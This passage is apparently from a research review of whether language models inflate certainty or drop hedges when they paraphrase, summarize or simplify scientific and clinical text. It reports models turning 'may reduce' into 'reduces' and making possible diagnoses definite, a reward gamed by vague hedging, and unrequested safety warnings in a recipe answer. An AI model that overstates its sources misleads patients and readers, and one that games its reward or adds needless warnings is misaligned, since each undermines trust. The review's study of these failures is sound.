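Quality ratings rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show which causes which, since people may also perceive good answers as more assertive. The hidden instruction for low assertiveness also complicates the result, because it told the model to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it didn't know the topic. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from the main comparison of errors, but the remaining answers could still have seemed evasive. Medical researchers who hedge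 carefully in an abstract do so because they know the limits of their evidence, so people who gave low marks to pretended ignorance might not mark down those hedges.

Hosking and colleagues have weaker evidence about preference training itself. At the same rated quality, the preference-trained Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere. But the two models differ in size, original training data and many other ways. Cohere had also used preference scores to fine-tune Command, though without the full reinforcement learning that Meta applied to Llama 2. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and recommend repeating it with equivalent base models.

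Building on findings like these, the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that preference training rewards seeming reliable, with no separate reward for having evidence, so models learn to assert things fluently whether or not they have grounds. DeVilling adds that better calibration wouldn't necessarily help, because a model could correctly estimate that 70% of its answers are right and still write "The answer is X" every time. But the essay contains no new measurements, and its claim that raters reward confidence is broader than Zhou's data, in which strengtheners lost slightly more often than they won.

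### What happens to emotion in summaries

Preference training can also change the emotional tone of summaries. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarize Reddit posts and news stories, then applied preference training with several values of β. They used software to score each summary's emotional tone and measured how much the scores varied. Less variation means more summaries sound neutral.

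| Training | β | Variation in emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 0.210 |
| With a reward model | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| With a reward model | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| With a reward model | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

The summaries became emotionally flatter with both methods. In a small human check, three annotators also rated the preference-trained summaries as more neutral. But the main conclusion, that the penalty for drifting from the starting model causes more of the loss than the reward model does, is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. A larger β should keep the trained model closer to its starting point, so the variation should move back up toward 0.210, but it fell to 0.073. The penalty could hold emotional words at their original frequency, but it shouldn't push them below it. Perhaps training ended far from the optimum, or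 some other part of the setup flattened the summaries.

The evidence that the penalty is responsible is also less clear than it looks. Krasitskii and colleagues traced how each part of the training objective raised or lowered the probability of emotional words, and they report that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression. But 82% appears to be the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative. The same calculation gives 58% for the reward model and 75% for a third component, which limits the size of each training step. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of one total. An earlier paper by the same team, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), does divide up a total, and it attributes 62% to the penalty and 28% to the reward model.

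Neither paper measures hedges. Replacing "deeply concerning" with a neutral phrase makes a summary less forceful, which is almost the opposite of certainty inflation. The experiments are still relevant because they compare one model's summaries before and after preference training, and a researcher could use the same design to count hedges instead of emotional words.

### Evidence that preference training adds hedges

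Many users complained that early chatbots hedged too much, and some evidence supports them. Hosking and colleagues asked two models for a recipe for sloe gin, a fruit liqueur. Command's response was simply a recipe, while Llama 2's response included unrequested warnings that making it at home "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and that some recipes may contain toxic ingredients. These warnings probably reflect the safety side of preference training, in which raters or developers reward caution about anything that might cause harm.

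Zhou's data also include exceptions, so preference training evidently doesn't remove hedges from every model. Six of the nine chat models in the main survey used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, but the smallest LLaMA-2 model and Claude Instant leaned toward weakeners, and Claude 2 was fairly balanced. The models produced "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" about two thousand times each.

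There is also a reason why some rewards would encourage hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which a judge compares the claims in a caption. A model could try to protect its score by writing "possibly a dog" instead of "a dog", since the judge would have trouble marking a vague claim as wrong. To discourage this, the method allows a certain number of uncertain phrases, depending on the caption's length, and cuts the reward for each one beyond that. If *n* is the number of excess phrases, the reward becomes

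reward × exp(−0.1 × *n*).

One excess hedging phrase cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. The listed phrases include "possibly", "perhaps", "appears" and "may be". So the designers saw over-hedging as a risk, and their remedy explicitly rewards a model for using fewer hedges. The penalty targets repeated hedging and leaves room for occasional doubt, but it doesn't measure whether the doubt was justified.

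The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect depends on who or what grades the answers. Crowdworkers who can't easily check an answer may favour the assertive version, while a judge that checks claims one by one may favour the version that claims less. Developers who train for safety may reward warnings about alcohol and medicine regardless of how the rest of the answer sounds.

The effect of preference training probably also depends on the kind of caveat. Llama 2 added warnings about gin but was also more assertive than Command at the same level of quality. A model might tell a patient to consult a doctor and, in the same reply, turn a trial's "may reduce" into "reduces". Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer, whereas dropping "may" changes a specific claim. A study that counted cautious words across the whole reply could therefore find more hedging even though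 the model had overstated the trial's finding. None of the evidence for over-hedging shows that preference-trained models preserve a source's hedges.

### From answering to rewriting

Almost all of the evidence on certainty comes from question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt rather than a source's. A rater might dislike "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" because they expect a chatbot to know the capital of Mauritania, but accept "the drug may reduce pain" in the summary of a trial.

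The bias could still carry over if a reward model lowers the score for doubtful wording wherever it occurs. Fein and colleagues removed much of the hedge penalty by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. That suggests the penalty depends on a fairly simple feature, which might well respond to hedges in other settings. But they located the direction using answers that began "I'm not entirely sure", a very different kind of hedge from a single "may" in the middle of a sentence about a drug.

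A direct test would give the same rewriting task to a base model and its post-trained version, but nobody appears to have published one. All five models in Belem and colleagues' study of rewriting had been instruction-tuned, so the study had no base model for comparison.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) includes a suitable pair of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B. It also warns that recent base models may have been trained on text written by other language models. If such a base model dropped as many hedges as its post-trained version, that would be weaker evidence against the preference explanation than it seems, because the base model could have learned to do so from chatbot text. An older base model such as davinci-002 avoids most of this problem.

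Existing preference data would allow a simpler test. One of the four datasets that Zhou's team pooled consists of human choices between summaries, though they don't report its results separately. A researcher could find the pairs in which one summary kept a hedge from the source and the other dropped it, then count how often raters chose each kind. That would measure the raters' bias in summarization without a base model.

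## Do caveats disappear even when the text need not get shorter?

Researchers have tested the compression explanation more directly than the preference explanation. Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite single sentences from science and radiology texts as other single sentences, so the models had little need to cut anything.

### One sentence in, one sentence out

The science texts were 397 findings from research papers, each a single sentence averaging 29 words. Each model rewrote every finding twice, once as a paraphrase and once as a sentence that a *New York Times* journalist might publish. The radiology texts were 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half expressing doubt and half sounding certain. The models paraphrased these sentences and, in a separate task, simplified them for patients. Every output had to be one sentence. None of the prompts set a word limit, although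 the simplification prompt asked for concise wording.

The five models were GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. Most are small or cheap models of the kind companies use for bulk work.

The researchers first tried to measure the change in certainty by scoring each text separately, but the scores clustered near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. So the researchers showed both texts to GPT-5.4-mini, without identifying the original, and asked which one presented its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The model judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the two answers favored different texts.

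They then checked this judge against 129 people, who rated 240 pairs from the science tasks. The people often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the group's average, while a typical person's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else. The judge's ratings are therefore a better guide to what readers think on average than the ratings of one randomly chosen reader.

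However, that check uses a rank correlation, which measures whether the judge orders the pairs correctly, from most deflated to most inflated. The correlation would hardly change if the judge rated every rewrite as slightly too certain, perhaps in response to the smoother style of model-written prose.

### How often certainty changed

The table shows the percentage of rewrites that expressed more or less certainty than the source. The ratio columns show the number of inflated rewrites divided by the number of deflated ones, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

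| Model | Science paraphrase | News rewrite | Ratio, science | Radiology paraphrase | Radiology simplification | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
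| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

Even plain paraphrasing of a science finding changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, for both science and radiology findings. GPT-5.4-nano was nearly balanced on science but inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it on radiology. Llama was balanced on science but deflated certainty more often on radiology.

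Random rewording could produce some inflation if most of the sources were tentative, because a tentative sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. Belem and colleagues checked this by ranking the sources by certainty and comparing the least certain quarter with the most certain quarter. On science findings, every model except GPT-5.4-nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain sources, but the models deflated only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the findings that were already confident. In one case, Gemini changed "provide sound evidence" of a relationship to "demonstrate a clear link".

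Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, but this doesn't explain the pattern either. When the researchers made the models always take the most probable next word, changes in certainty became more common and most of the additional changes were increases, so the more certain wording was apparently the models' default.

The models weren't simply correcting hedges that they considered too cautious. The team asked them how far they agreed with each science finding, and their answers had a correlation of about −0.1 with the changes in certainty. The correlation would have been positive if the models had strengthened claims they believed and weakened claims they doubted.

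### Holding length constant

Rewriting a single sentence puts little pressure on a model to shorten it, but the model can still do so. Belem and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicted inflation from the relative change in length, the similarity in meaning between the two texts, the model and the task. The coefficient for length was −0.96, so shorter outputs were more likely to be inflated. News rewriting had a coefficient of 0.74 relative to paraphrasing, so it was more likely to produce inflation when length and the other variables were held constant.

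If the regression is logistic, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, these numbers can be converted into changes in odds. Cutting a sentence to half its length would multiply the odds of inflation by exp(0.96 × 0.5), or about 1.6. Asking for a news sentence, with no change in length, would multiply them by exp(0.74), or about 2.1, so the task would matter more than halving the length.

The regression shows that news rewriting inflates more than paraphrasing at the same length, but not how often either task inflates when the output is as long as the source. To measure that, the researchers selected the outputs that were within one word of the source's length. Several models still inflated about 45% to 55% of these news rewrites, compared with a five-model average of 39.7% across news rewrites of all lengths. Those models therefore inflated no less often than usual when the text didn't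 shrink, which the compression explanation can't account for.

For example, the source for one finding has 22 words and begins "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can help amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4-nano's news version has 19 words and keeps "provide evidence that". Qwen's has 21 words and begins "Researchers have discovered that". Seven of those words add "offering new hope for advanced healing therapies", so Qwen had room to keep the original hedge.

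Sometimes the more assertive version is much longer. Another 22-word source described a theory about ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into cells, as "consistent with" experiments in which two properties were "correlated". Claude Haiku's 33-word version states that the channels' behavior "is controlled by" one of the properties and calls this "a discovery confirmed by genetic studies".

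In the matched-length comparison, the models chose their own output lengths, so the outputs that happened to match may differ from the rest in other ways. The direction of the changes also varied considerably between models and tasks, and the 45% to 55% figure applies to news rewriting, where the prompt itself could encourage stronger claims. The results rule out compression as the only cause, but it could still be part of the cause, since shorter outputs inflated claims more.

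### What the prompts contributed

The prompt for science paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source. This is a serious problem for a study of hedges, because a model that can't reuse "suggest" has to find a substitute, such as the slightly stronger "indicate" or the slightly weaker "hint". This rule probably accounts for some of the 37.5% to 64%. But it doesn't favor stronger or weaker wording, so it can explain frequent changes more easily than a tendency to strengthen claims.

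The news prompt had no such rule, and GPT-5.4-nano often kept the source's verbs. But the prompt invited the models to write in a particular genre, and Claude Haiku and Gemini used openings typical of science journalism, such as "Researchers have discovered", as the convention explanation predicts. However, the models changed certainty more often than human journalists did with the same findings, so they weren't just reproducing the average news story.

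Radiology paraphrasing avoids both problems because the prompt asked for a one-sentence paraphrase without banning the source's phrases or suggesting another genre. Belem and colleagues also ran this task and news rewriting on larger models. The deflation figures in the table are the total rate of change minus the rate of inflation.

| Model | News: inflated | News: deflated | Radiology paraphrase: inflated | Radiology paraphrase: deflated |
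|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

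All of these eight models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 inflated radiology paraphrases more often than they deflated them, so the tendency doesn't depend on a journalistic prompt or a ban on copying. This evidence is limited because the outputs could still be shorter than their sources, and humans checked the judge only on science pairs.

The news columns are less uniform. GPT-5.4 deflated news rewrites twice as often as it inflated them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did the opposite by a wider margin. Both received the same request and sources, so a shared convention of science journalism could explain this only if it affected the two models very differently. Differences in post-training could also explain it, but so could other differences between the companies' models.

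### Slight shifts and a judge that may lean

Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs that the judge labelled "clearly" different, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still inflated 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they deflated. The headline figures therefore show the direction of the changes fairly well but are a poor guide to their severity, because they include many changes that a reader would probably overlook.

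A biased judge would also distort the results most when shifts are small. Early in the project, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini as a judge on 100 pairs written to express equal certainty. It rated the rewrite more certain in nine pairs and less certain in four. The other 87 were ties or inconsistent answers. With only 13 decided pairs, a 9–4 split could easily be chance, and some pairs may not have been exactly equal. The researchers also revised the judge's instructions afterward. But if the final judge has the same bias, it adds about five percentage points to the gap between inflation and deflation.

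This matters most for science paraphrasing, where the judge found inflation in 26.7% of paraphrases and deflation in 23.9%, averaged over the five models. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the possible lean. The gap for news rewriting was 15.1 points, so most of it would remain after correcting for the same lean.

Some individual judgments are also odd. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude on this study". A model simplified this to say it was difficult to determine whether there was fluid. The judge rated the new sentence as clearly more certain, although both sentences leave the question open.

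Belem and colleagues got somewhat reassuring results when they repeated the analysis with a second evaluator, a classifier trained on certainty ratings that Wührl's team had collected from people. The classifier scores one text at a time, and in a controlled test it detected lowered certainty much better than raised certainty, so it should undercount inflation. Averaged over the models, it still found inflation in 20.0% of science paraphrases and deflation in 10.4%. Inflation was more common than deflation for every model except GPT-5.4-nano.

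The classifier matched people's ratings less closely than the judge did, and the two gave different results for Llama. On radiology paraphrases, the classifier labeled 11.8% of Llama's outputs as inflated and 1.2% as deflated, whereas the judge's ratings had shown Llama deflating more often in radiology overall. Whether Llama is an exception may therefore depend on the evaluator.

Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and 800 findings sections from X-ray reports. In the abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, and they raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. These are the most lopsided ratios in the study, but they are weak evidence about the effect of length. They combine results from paraphrases of roughly the original length and one-sentence summaries, so compression could have caused much of the imbalance.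 The researchers also haven't checked the document-level judge against human ratings.

### Clinical notes rewritten for patients

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) compares a task that requires shortening with one that doesn't. The study used 1,200 clinical documents averaging 572 words, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b) rewrote each document as a concise summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language revision for the patient. The instructions for the revision didn't mention length.

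A rule-based program had already located 9,184 cues in the documents, which are phrases that state how certain a medical finding is, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". The researchers sorted the cues into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and under investigation, as in "rule out pneumonia". They then searched each new version for the finding and checked whether it still had the same level.

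The table shows the results for ordinary prompts. The last four columns are percentages of the findings that the new version retained.

| Model and task | Findings retained | Same level | Made definite | Smaller shift or extra hedging | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, revision | 32.8% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 5.1% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
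| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revision | 46.5% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, revision | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

About two in five retained findings became definite. For all three models, the plain-language revision kept the original level of certainty less often than the summary did. If lack of space were the main cause, the summaries should have done worse.

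Du and colleagues don't report how long the outputs were, so the two tasks aren't matched for length. Other evidence suggests that the revisions weren't especially short. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies in which models rewrote such reports for patients. The new reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions, explanations and analogies. Only some of Du's documents were radiology reports, but explaining a pathology report to a patient calls for the same kinds of additions.

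The gap between the tasks is less certain than it looks. The last column of the table is the share of findings left over after adding up the published categories, and it is larger for revisions. If all these unclassified findings had kept their level, Claude Haiku's revisions would score 49.9% and its summaries 51.1%, and most of the gap would vanish. The "made definite" column is less affected by this problem, and revisions are worse there by about three to five percentage points.

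### What counts as a lost hedge

Negations are a bigger difficulty. About 35% of the 9,184 cues are words such as "no" and "denies", which express certainty that something is absent. A model would rarely turn "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia", but it might well write "we did not find pneumonia". A scoring program that looks for a fixed list of cues might miss "did not find" and could then count the finding as definite, as if the model had dropped the cue.

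Suppose that negations also make up 35% of the findings that Gemini retained in its revisions. If the program wrongly counted all of these negations as definite, only about 11% of the real hedges became definite. If it counted none of them that way, about 66% did. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the published totals, which don't separate negations from hedges.

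Lay rewording causes a similar problem for the findings themselves. The program searched for the original term, a close variant, or a phrase that a medical dictionary links to the same concept, so it could count a finding as omitted when a revision replaced "pleural effusion" with an informal description. Claude Haiku's revisions retained only a third of the findings by this measure, and the program couldn't check the hedges on findings it didn't locate. The source labels also contain mistakes. Two of the researchers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of them and found that 82% were correct on average.

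Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies, so they can be roughly compared. When it simplified single radiology sentences for Belem's team, certainty rose or fell in 20.1% of cases. In Du's revisions, 45% of the retained findings became definite. Part of the difference may be real. A long hospital record gives a model much more to reorganize than one sentence does, and half of Belem's sentences expressed no uncertainty in the first place. Belem's prompt also told the model to keep all the clinical information and add no interpretations. But Belem's figure comes from a judge that read both sentences, while Du's comes from a program that matched phrases, so "two in five" probably overestimates how many hedges were lost.

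### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

Models might also lose hedges because they misunderstand them. Du and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages, 100 from each of five levels of certainty, with definitions of the levels. The model had to find the words that showed how certain the finding was and choose the correct level. It chose correctly for 78.4% of the passages, although when revising text, it had kept the original level for only 39% of the findings it retained.

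Negations made up a fifth of the test and were the easiest part. On a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels, where 100 is perfect, Gemini scored 94.6 for negations, 72.2 for "probable" and 67.0 for "possible", so it was less reliable with ordinary hedges than the overall figure suggests. It also had only a short passage to read, while the rewriting tasks involved a whole document. Its accuracy in labelling each passage didn't fall when it was given up to five at once.

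The pattern of errors is stronger evidence against misunderstanding. A model that confuses "probable" with "possible" should often replace one with the other, but only about 4% to 6% of retained findings shifted partway toward certainty, while roughly 40% became definite. Even if many of those were wrongly scored negations, the test suggests that recognizing hedges isn't the main obstacle. Telling the models not to make uncertain statements definite also improved the results, as a similar instruction did in Belem's study. That would be unlikely if the models couldn't identify such statements.

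Du and colleagues conclude that the models recognize uncertainty but give it a low priority when they write. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from training data whose writers had removed hedges for simplicity. This is a version of the convention explanation, but preference training could have taught the same priority. The patient prompt also asked for "plain, direct" language in a calm and supportive tone, and a model might treat "possible cancer" as a poor fit for that request.

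### Evidence from ordinary use

Outside controlled rewriting tasks, the evidence is looser, but some of it comes from very light editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using comments from a human expert. In one version of the task, the models were supposed to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude Haiku model removed "perhaps", even though it lengthened the passage from 32 words to 47. It also reversed the student's claim that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, writing instead that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

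This is a single example, and the expert's comments may have encouraged a firmer conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't count hedges, but they found that models changed the meaning of essays much more than the students' own revisions did, even when asked for minimal edits. In a separate experiment, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a model were more likely to take a neutral position. Help from a model therefore doesn't always make writing more opinionated, though a neutral essay can still state each claim without hedges.

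Hedges have also become rarer in machine learning, where researchers use language models heavily. In the papers collected in *SciZoom* (2026), the frequency of ten common hedging words fell 22.8% after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words of abstract. Shorter abstracts alone wouldn't lower a rate per thousand words. But the comparison can't show that models removed the hedges, because the papers' topics changed over the same period and researchers may have grown bolder for other reasons.

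Some clinics use software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. Clinicians' corrections to these drafts provide a check that doesn't rely on an automated judge of certainty. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 sections of such drafts with the notes that clinicians finally approved. In about 90% of sections, clinicians made no replacements that affected hedging. In the rest, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain.

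That ratio is close to what Belem and colleagues found for several models, but it measures something different. The software was turning a conversation into a note, so it had no written source whose length or hedges it could match. Clinicians may also add "possible" to protect themselves or because they have learned more since the appointment. And in more than a third of the sections with hedging replacements, clinicians made the opposite correction, removing doubt the software had added or strengthening a statement it had left too weak.

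## Do human summarizers lose caveats under the same pressure?

Human summarizers also have to cut material, but they haven't been through preference training. If they lost as many caveats as models do on the same task, there would be little reason to blame preference training for the loss. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the same medical articles by models and human experts.

### Articles, experts and models

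Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 covered 100 full-length medical articles.

Two researchers then labeled each text "generalized" if its claims about results included at least one generic statement, present-tense result or recommendation, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and largely agreed.

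The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for clinicians. The experts' odds of writing a generalized conclusion were about 1.35 times those of the original articles. With only 100 articles, that difference wasn't statistically significant, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The models' odds were 6.72 times those of the articles and 4.85 times those of the experts.

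If 40% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries were, which is about twice the share, not five times. The figure is also an average weighted toward one older model, since four of the six sets of model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

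### Were the summaries the same length?

Peters and Chin-Yee asked the models for a title so that their summaries would match the format of *Journal Watch* items. But they don't report how long the summaries were, so the comparison can't show how people and models behave under the same length limit.

Length matters because a single broad claim is enough for a whole summary to count as generalized. Suppose every sentence, whoever writes it, has a 10% chance of containing such a claim. A four-sentence summary would then be generalized 34% of the time and a twelve-sentence summary 72% of the time. The odds ratio would be 4.85, the same as the published figure. The 10% rate and the summary lengths are invented, but the example shows that models could get this result just by writing summaries three times as long as the experts'.

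If the models wrote longer summaries than people did, compression would be an even worse explanation, because the models would have lost scope limits despite having more room. If they wrote shorter ones, compression could account for part of the gap. *Not too long do read* (2025), an evaluation of very short science summaries, gives some indirect evidence. Nearly all the models exceeded the intended length, and their summaries generally named fewer specific things per word than human ones did, so people fitted more detail into less space, at least in that task.

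The experts may also have had another place for broad claims. NEJM Clinician, the successor to *Journal Watch*, pairs concise summaries with separate commentary on what the research means in practice. NEJM Group's page for *NEJM Journal Watch* describes a similar role for its physicians' commentary. An expert can recommend a treatment in the commentary and keep the summary narrow, whereas a chatbot asked for a summary puts everything in one text. Peters and Chin-Yee don't say whether they coded the commentary.

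Many of the changes saved no space. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with less cancer, in a sentence four words longer than the original.

The study's main rates depend largely on tense. For the four older models, as many summaries went from restricted to generalized as went from past to present tense, under every prompt. This follows from the definitions, since generic statements are also in the present tense. Many of these summaries still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", so the study measures lost limits on scope rather than increased certainty.

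### What the spread between models rules out

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had restricted conclusions and 20 had generalized ones. A model therefore had four times as many chances to broaden a conclusion as to narrow one, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the abstracts in which it was possible. The results are for the simplest prompt, which just asked for a summary.

| Model | Restricted abstracts broadened | Generalized abstracts narrowed |
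|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed conclusions at about the same rate, as random rewording would. Claude 2 was also balanced, and its summaries of the medical abstracts included one fewer generalized text than the originals. LLaMA 3.3 broadened nearly every conclusion it could have broadened. The often-quoted figure of 73% also comes from LLaMA 3.3, with a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies.

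A universal limit on what fits in a summary can't explain this range. The models received the same abstracts and the same request, with no word limit, yet LLaMA broadened five times as many conclusions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compression could explain that gap only if LLaMA wrote much shorter summaries or gave scope limits a much lower priority. In the second case, something other than the need for brevity must have set the priority.

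The differences between models are also hard to square with a simple preference explanation, because all ten had been through post-training. Preference training would have to penalize scope limits at some companies but not at others. Peters and Chin-Yee find some support for a role of post-training in the results for ChatGPT-4.5, which broadened claims less than ChatGPT-4o and was then available only as a research preview. This is weak evidence, because a preview can have had as much preference training as a finished product.

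Claude's record also looks slightly better in the paper's text than in its numbers. Peters and Chin-Yee report a significant difference from the original abstracts for ChatGPT-4.5 but not for any Claude model. On the medical abstracts, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 20 more generalized texts than there were among the originals, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 21 more. Neither result passes the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set for this analysis. The models also ran at different randomness settings, which affected the results, so small gaps between them mean little.

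Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, whose judge rated half of Claude Haiku 4.5's news rewrites as more certain than the originals. They tested a newer, smaller model on a different task and measured certainty rather than scope, but the result suggests that Claude still overstates claims in some kinds of rewriting.

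### When a broader claim is reasonable

Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening as an error, even when the evidence supported the broader claim. They accept that generalizing is essential to science and that the public wants to know what a result means for people now. The bariatric surgery summary, for instance, kept the population, the comparison and the word "associated", so its use of "is" would mislead few readers.

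Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that the study measures faithfulness to wording and can't show that models distort evidence. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, while discussion sections often go well beyond the data. Readers expect some of that interpretation in a summary. If so, a model that writes "the intervention reduces anxiety" may be writing a normal summary, and the study marks it down for not writing an abstract.

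When the study came out, Peters warned in an email quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that a generalization can look harmless or even useful until a reader notices that it has changed what the research meant. The warning fits LLaMA's summary of the diabetes trial, which added a claim about safety. The headline rates don't separate this kind of change from a change of "was" to "is", which the warning describes poorly.

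Grawitch's objection is weaker against the comparison with experts. In that comparison, the source was the full article, and *Journal Watch* authors didn't broaden conclusions significantly, even though they were also writing for readers who wanted practical information. But Grawitch also regards expert summaries for clinicians as an unusually restrained genre. The dispute is then about which kind of human writer a model should resemble, which is close to the question the convention explanation raises.

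Grawitch also gave the study's three prompts to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Peters and Chin-Yee's paper as the text. Their summaries didn't reliably broaden the paper's claims. Grawitch calls this an anecdote. The test used only one paper, and models are probably least likely to overgeneralize a paper about overgeneralization.

### The habits of science writers

Human writers have given models many broad claims to copy. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), in its chapter on exaggeration, cites several studies that compared press releases with the papers behind them and found a marked tendency to sensationalize. Belem and colleagues, citing earlier work, say the media inflate around 30% of findings.

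Human summarizers lost caveats in covering Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Utrecht University announced in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the researchers measured how broad the conclusions were and deliberately did not judge their accuracy. Live Science reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, although the comparison with experts did not include any Llama model.

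Scientists also drop caveats when they summarize their own work. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals contained a generalized conclusion (the overall total minus the medical abstracts), compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. Leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, which may explain some of the difference.

| Who wrote the text | Generalized, medical (of 100) | Generalized, general science (of 100) |
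|---|---|---|
| Authors of the abstracts | 20 | 88 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | 86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 91 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 83 |

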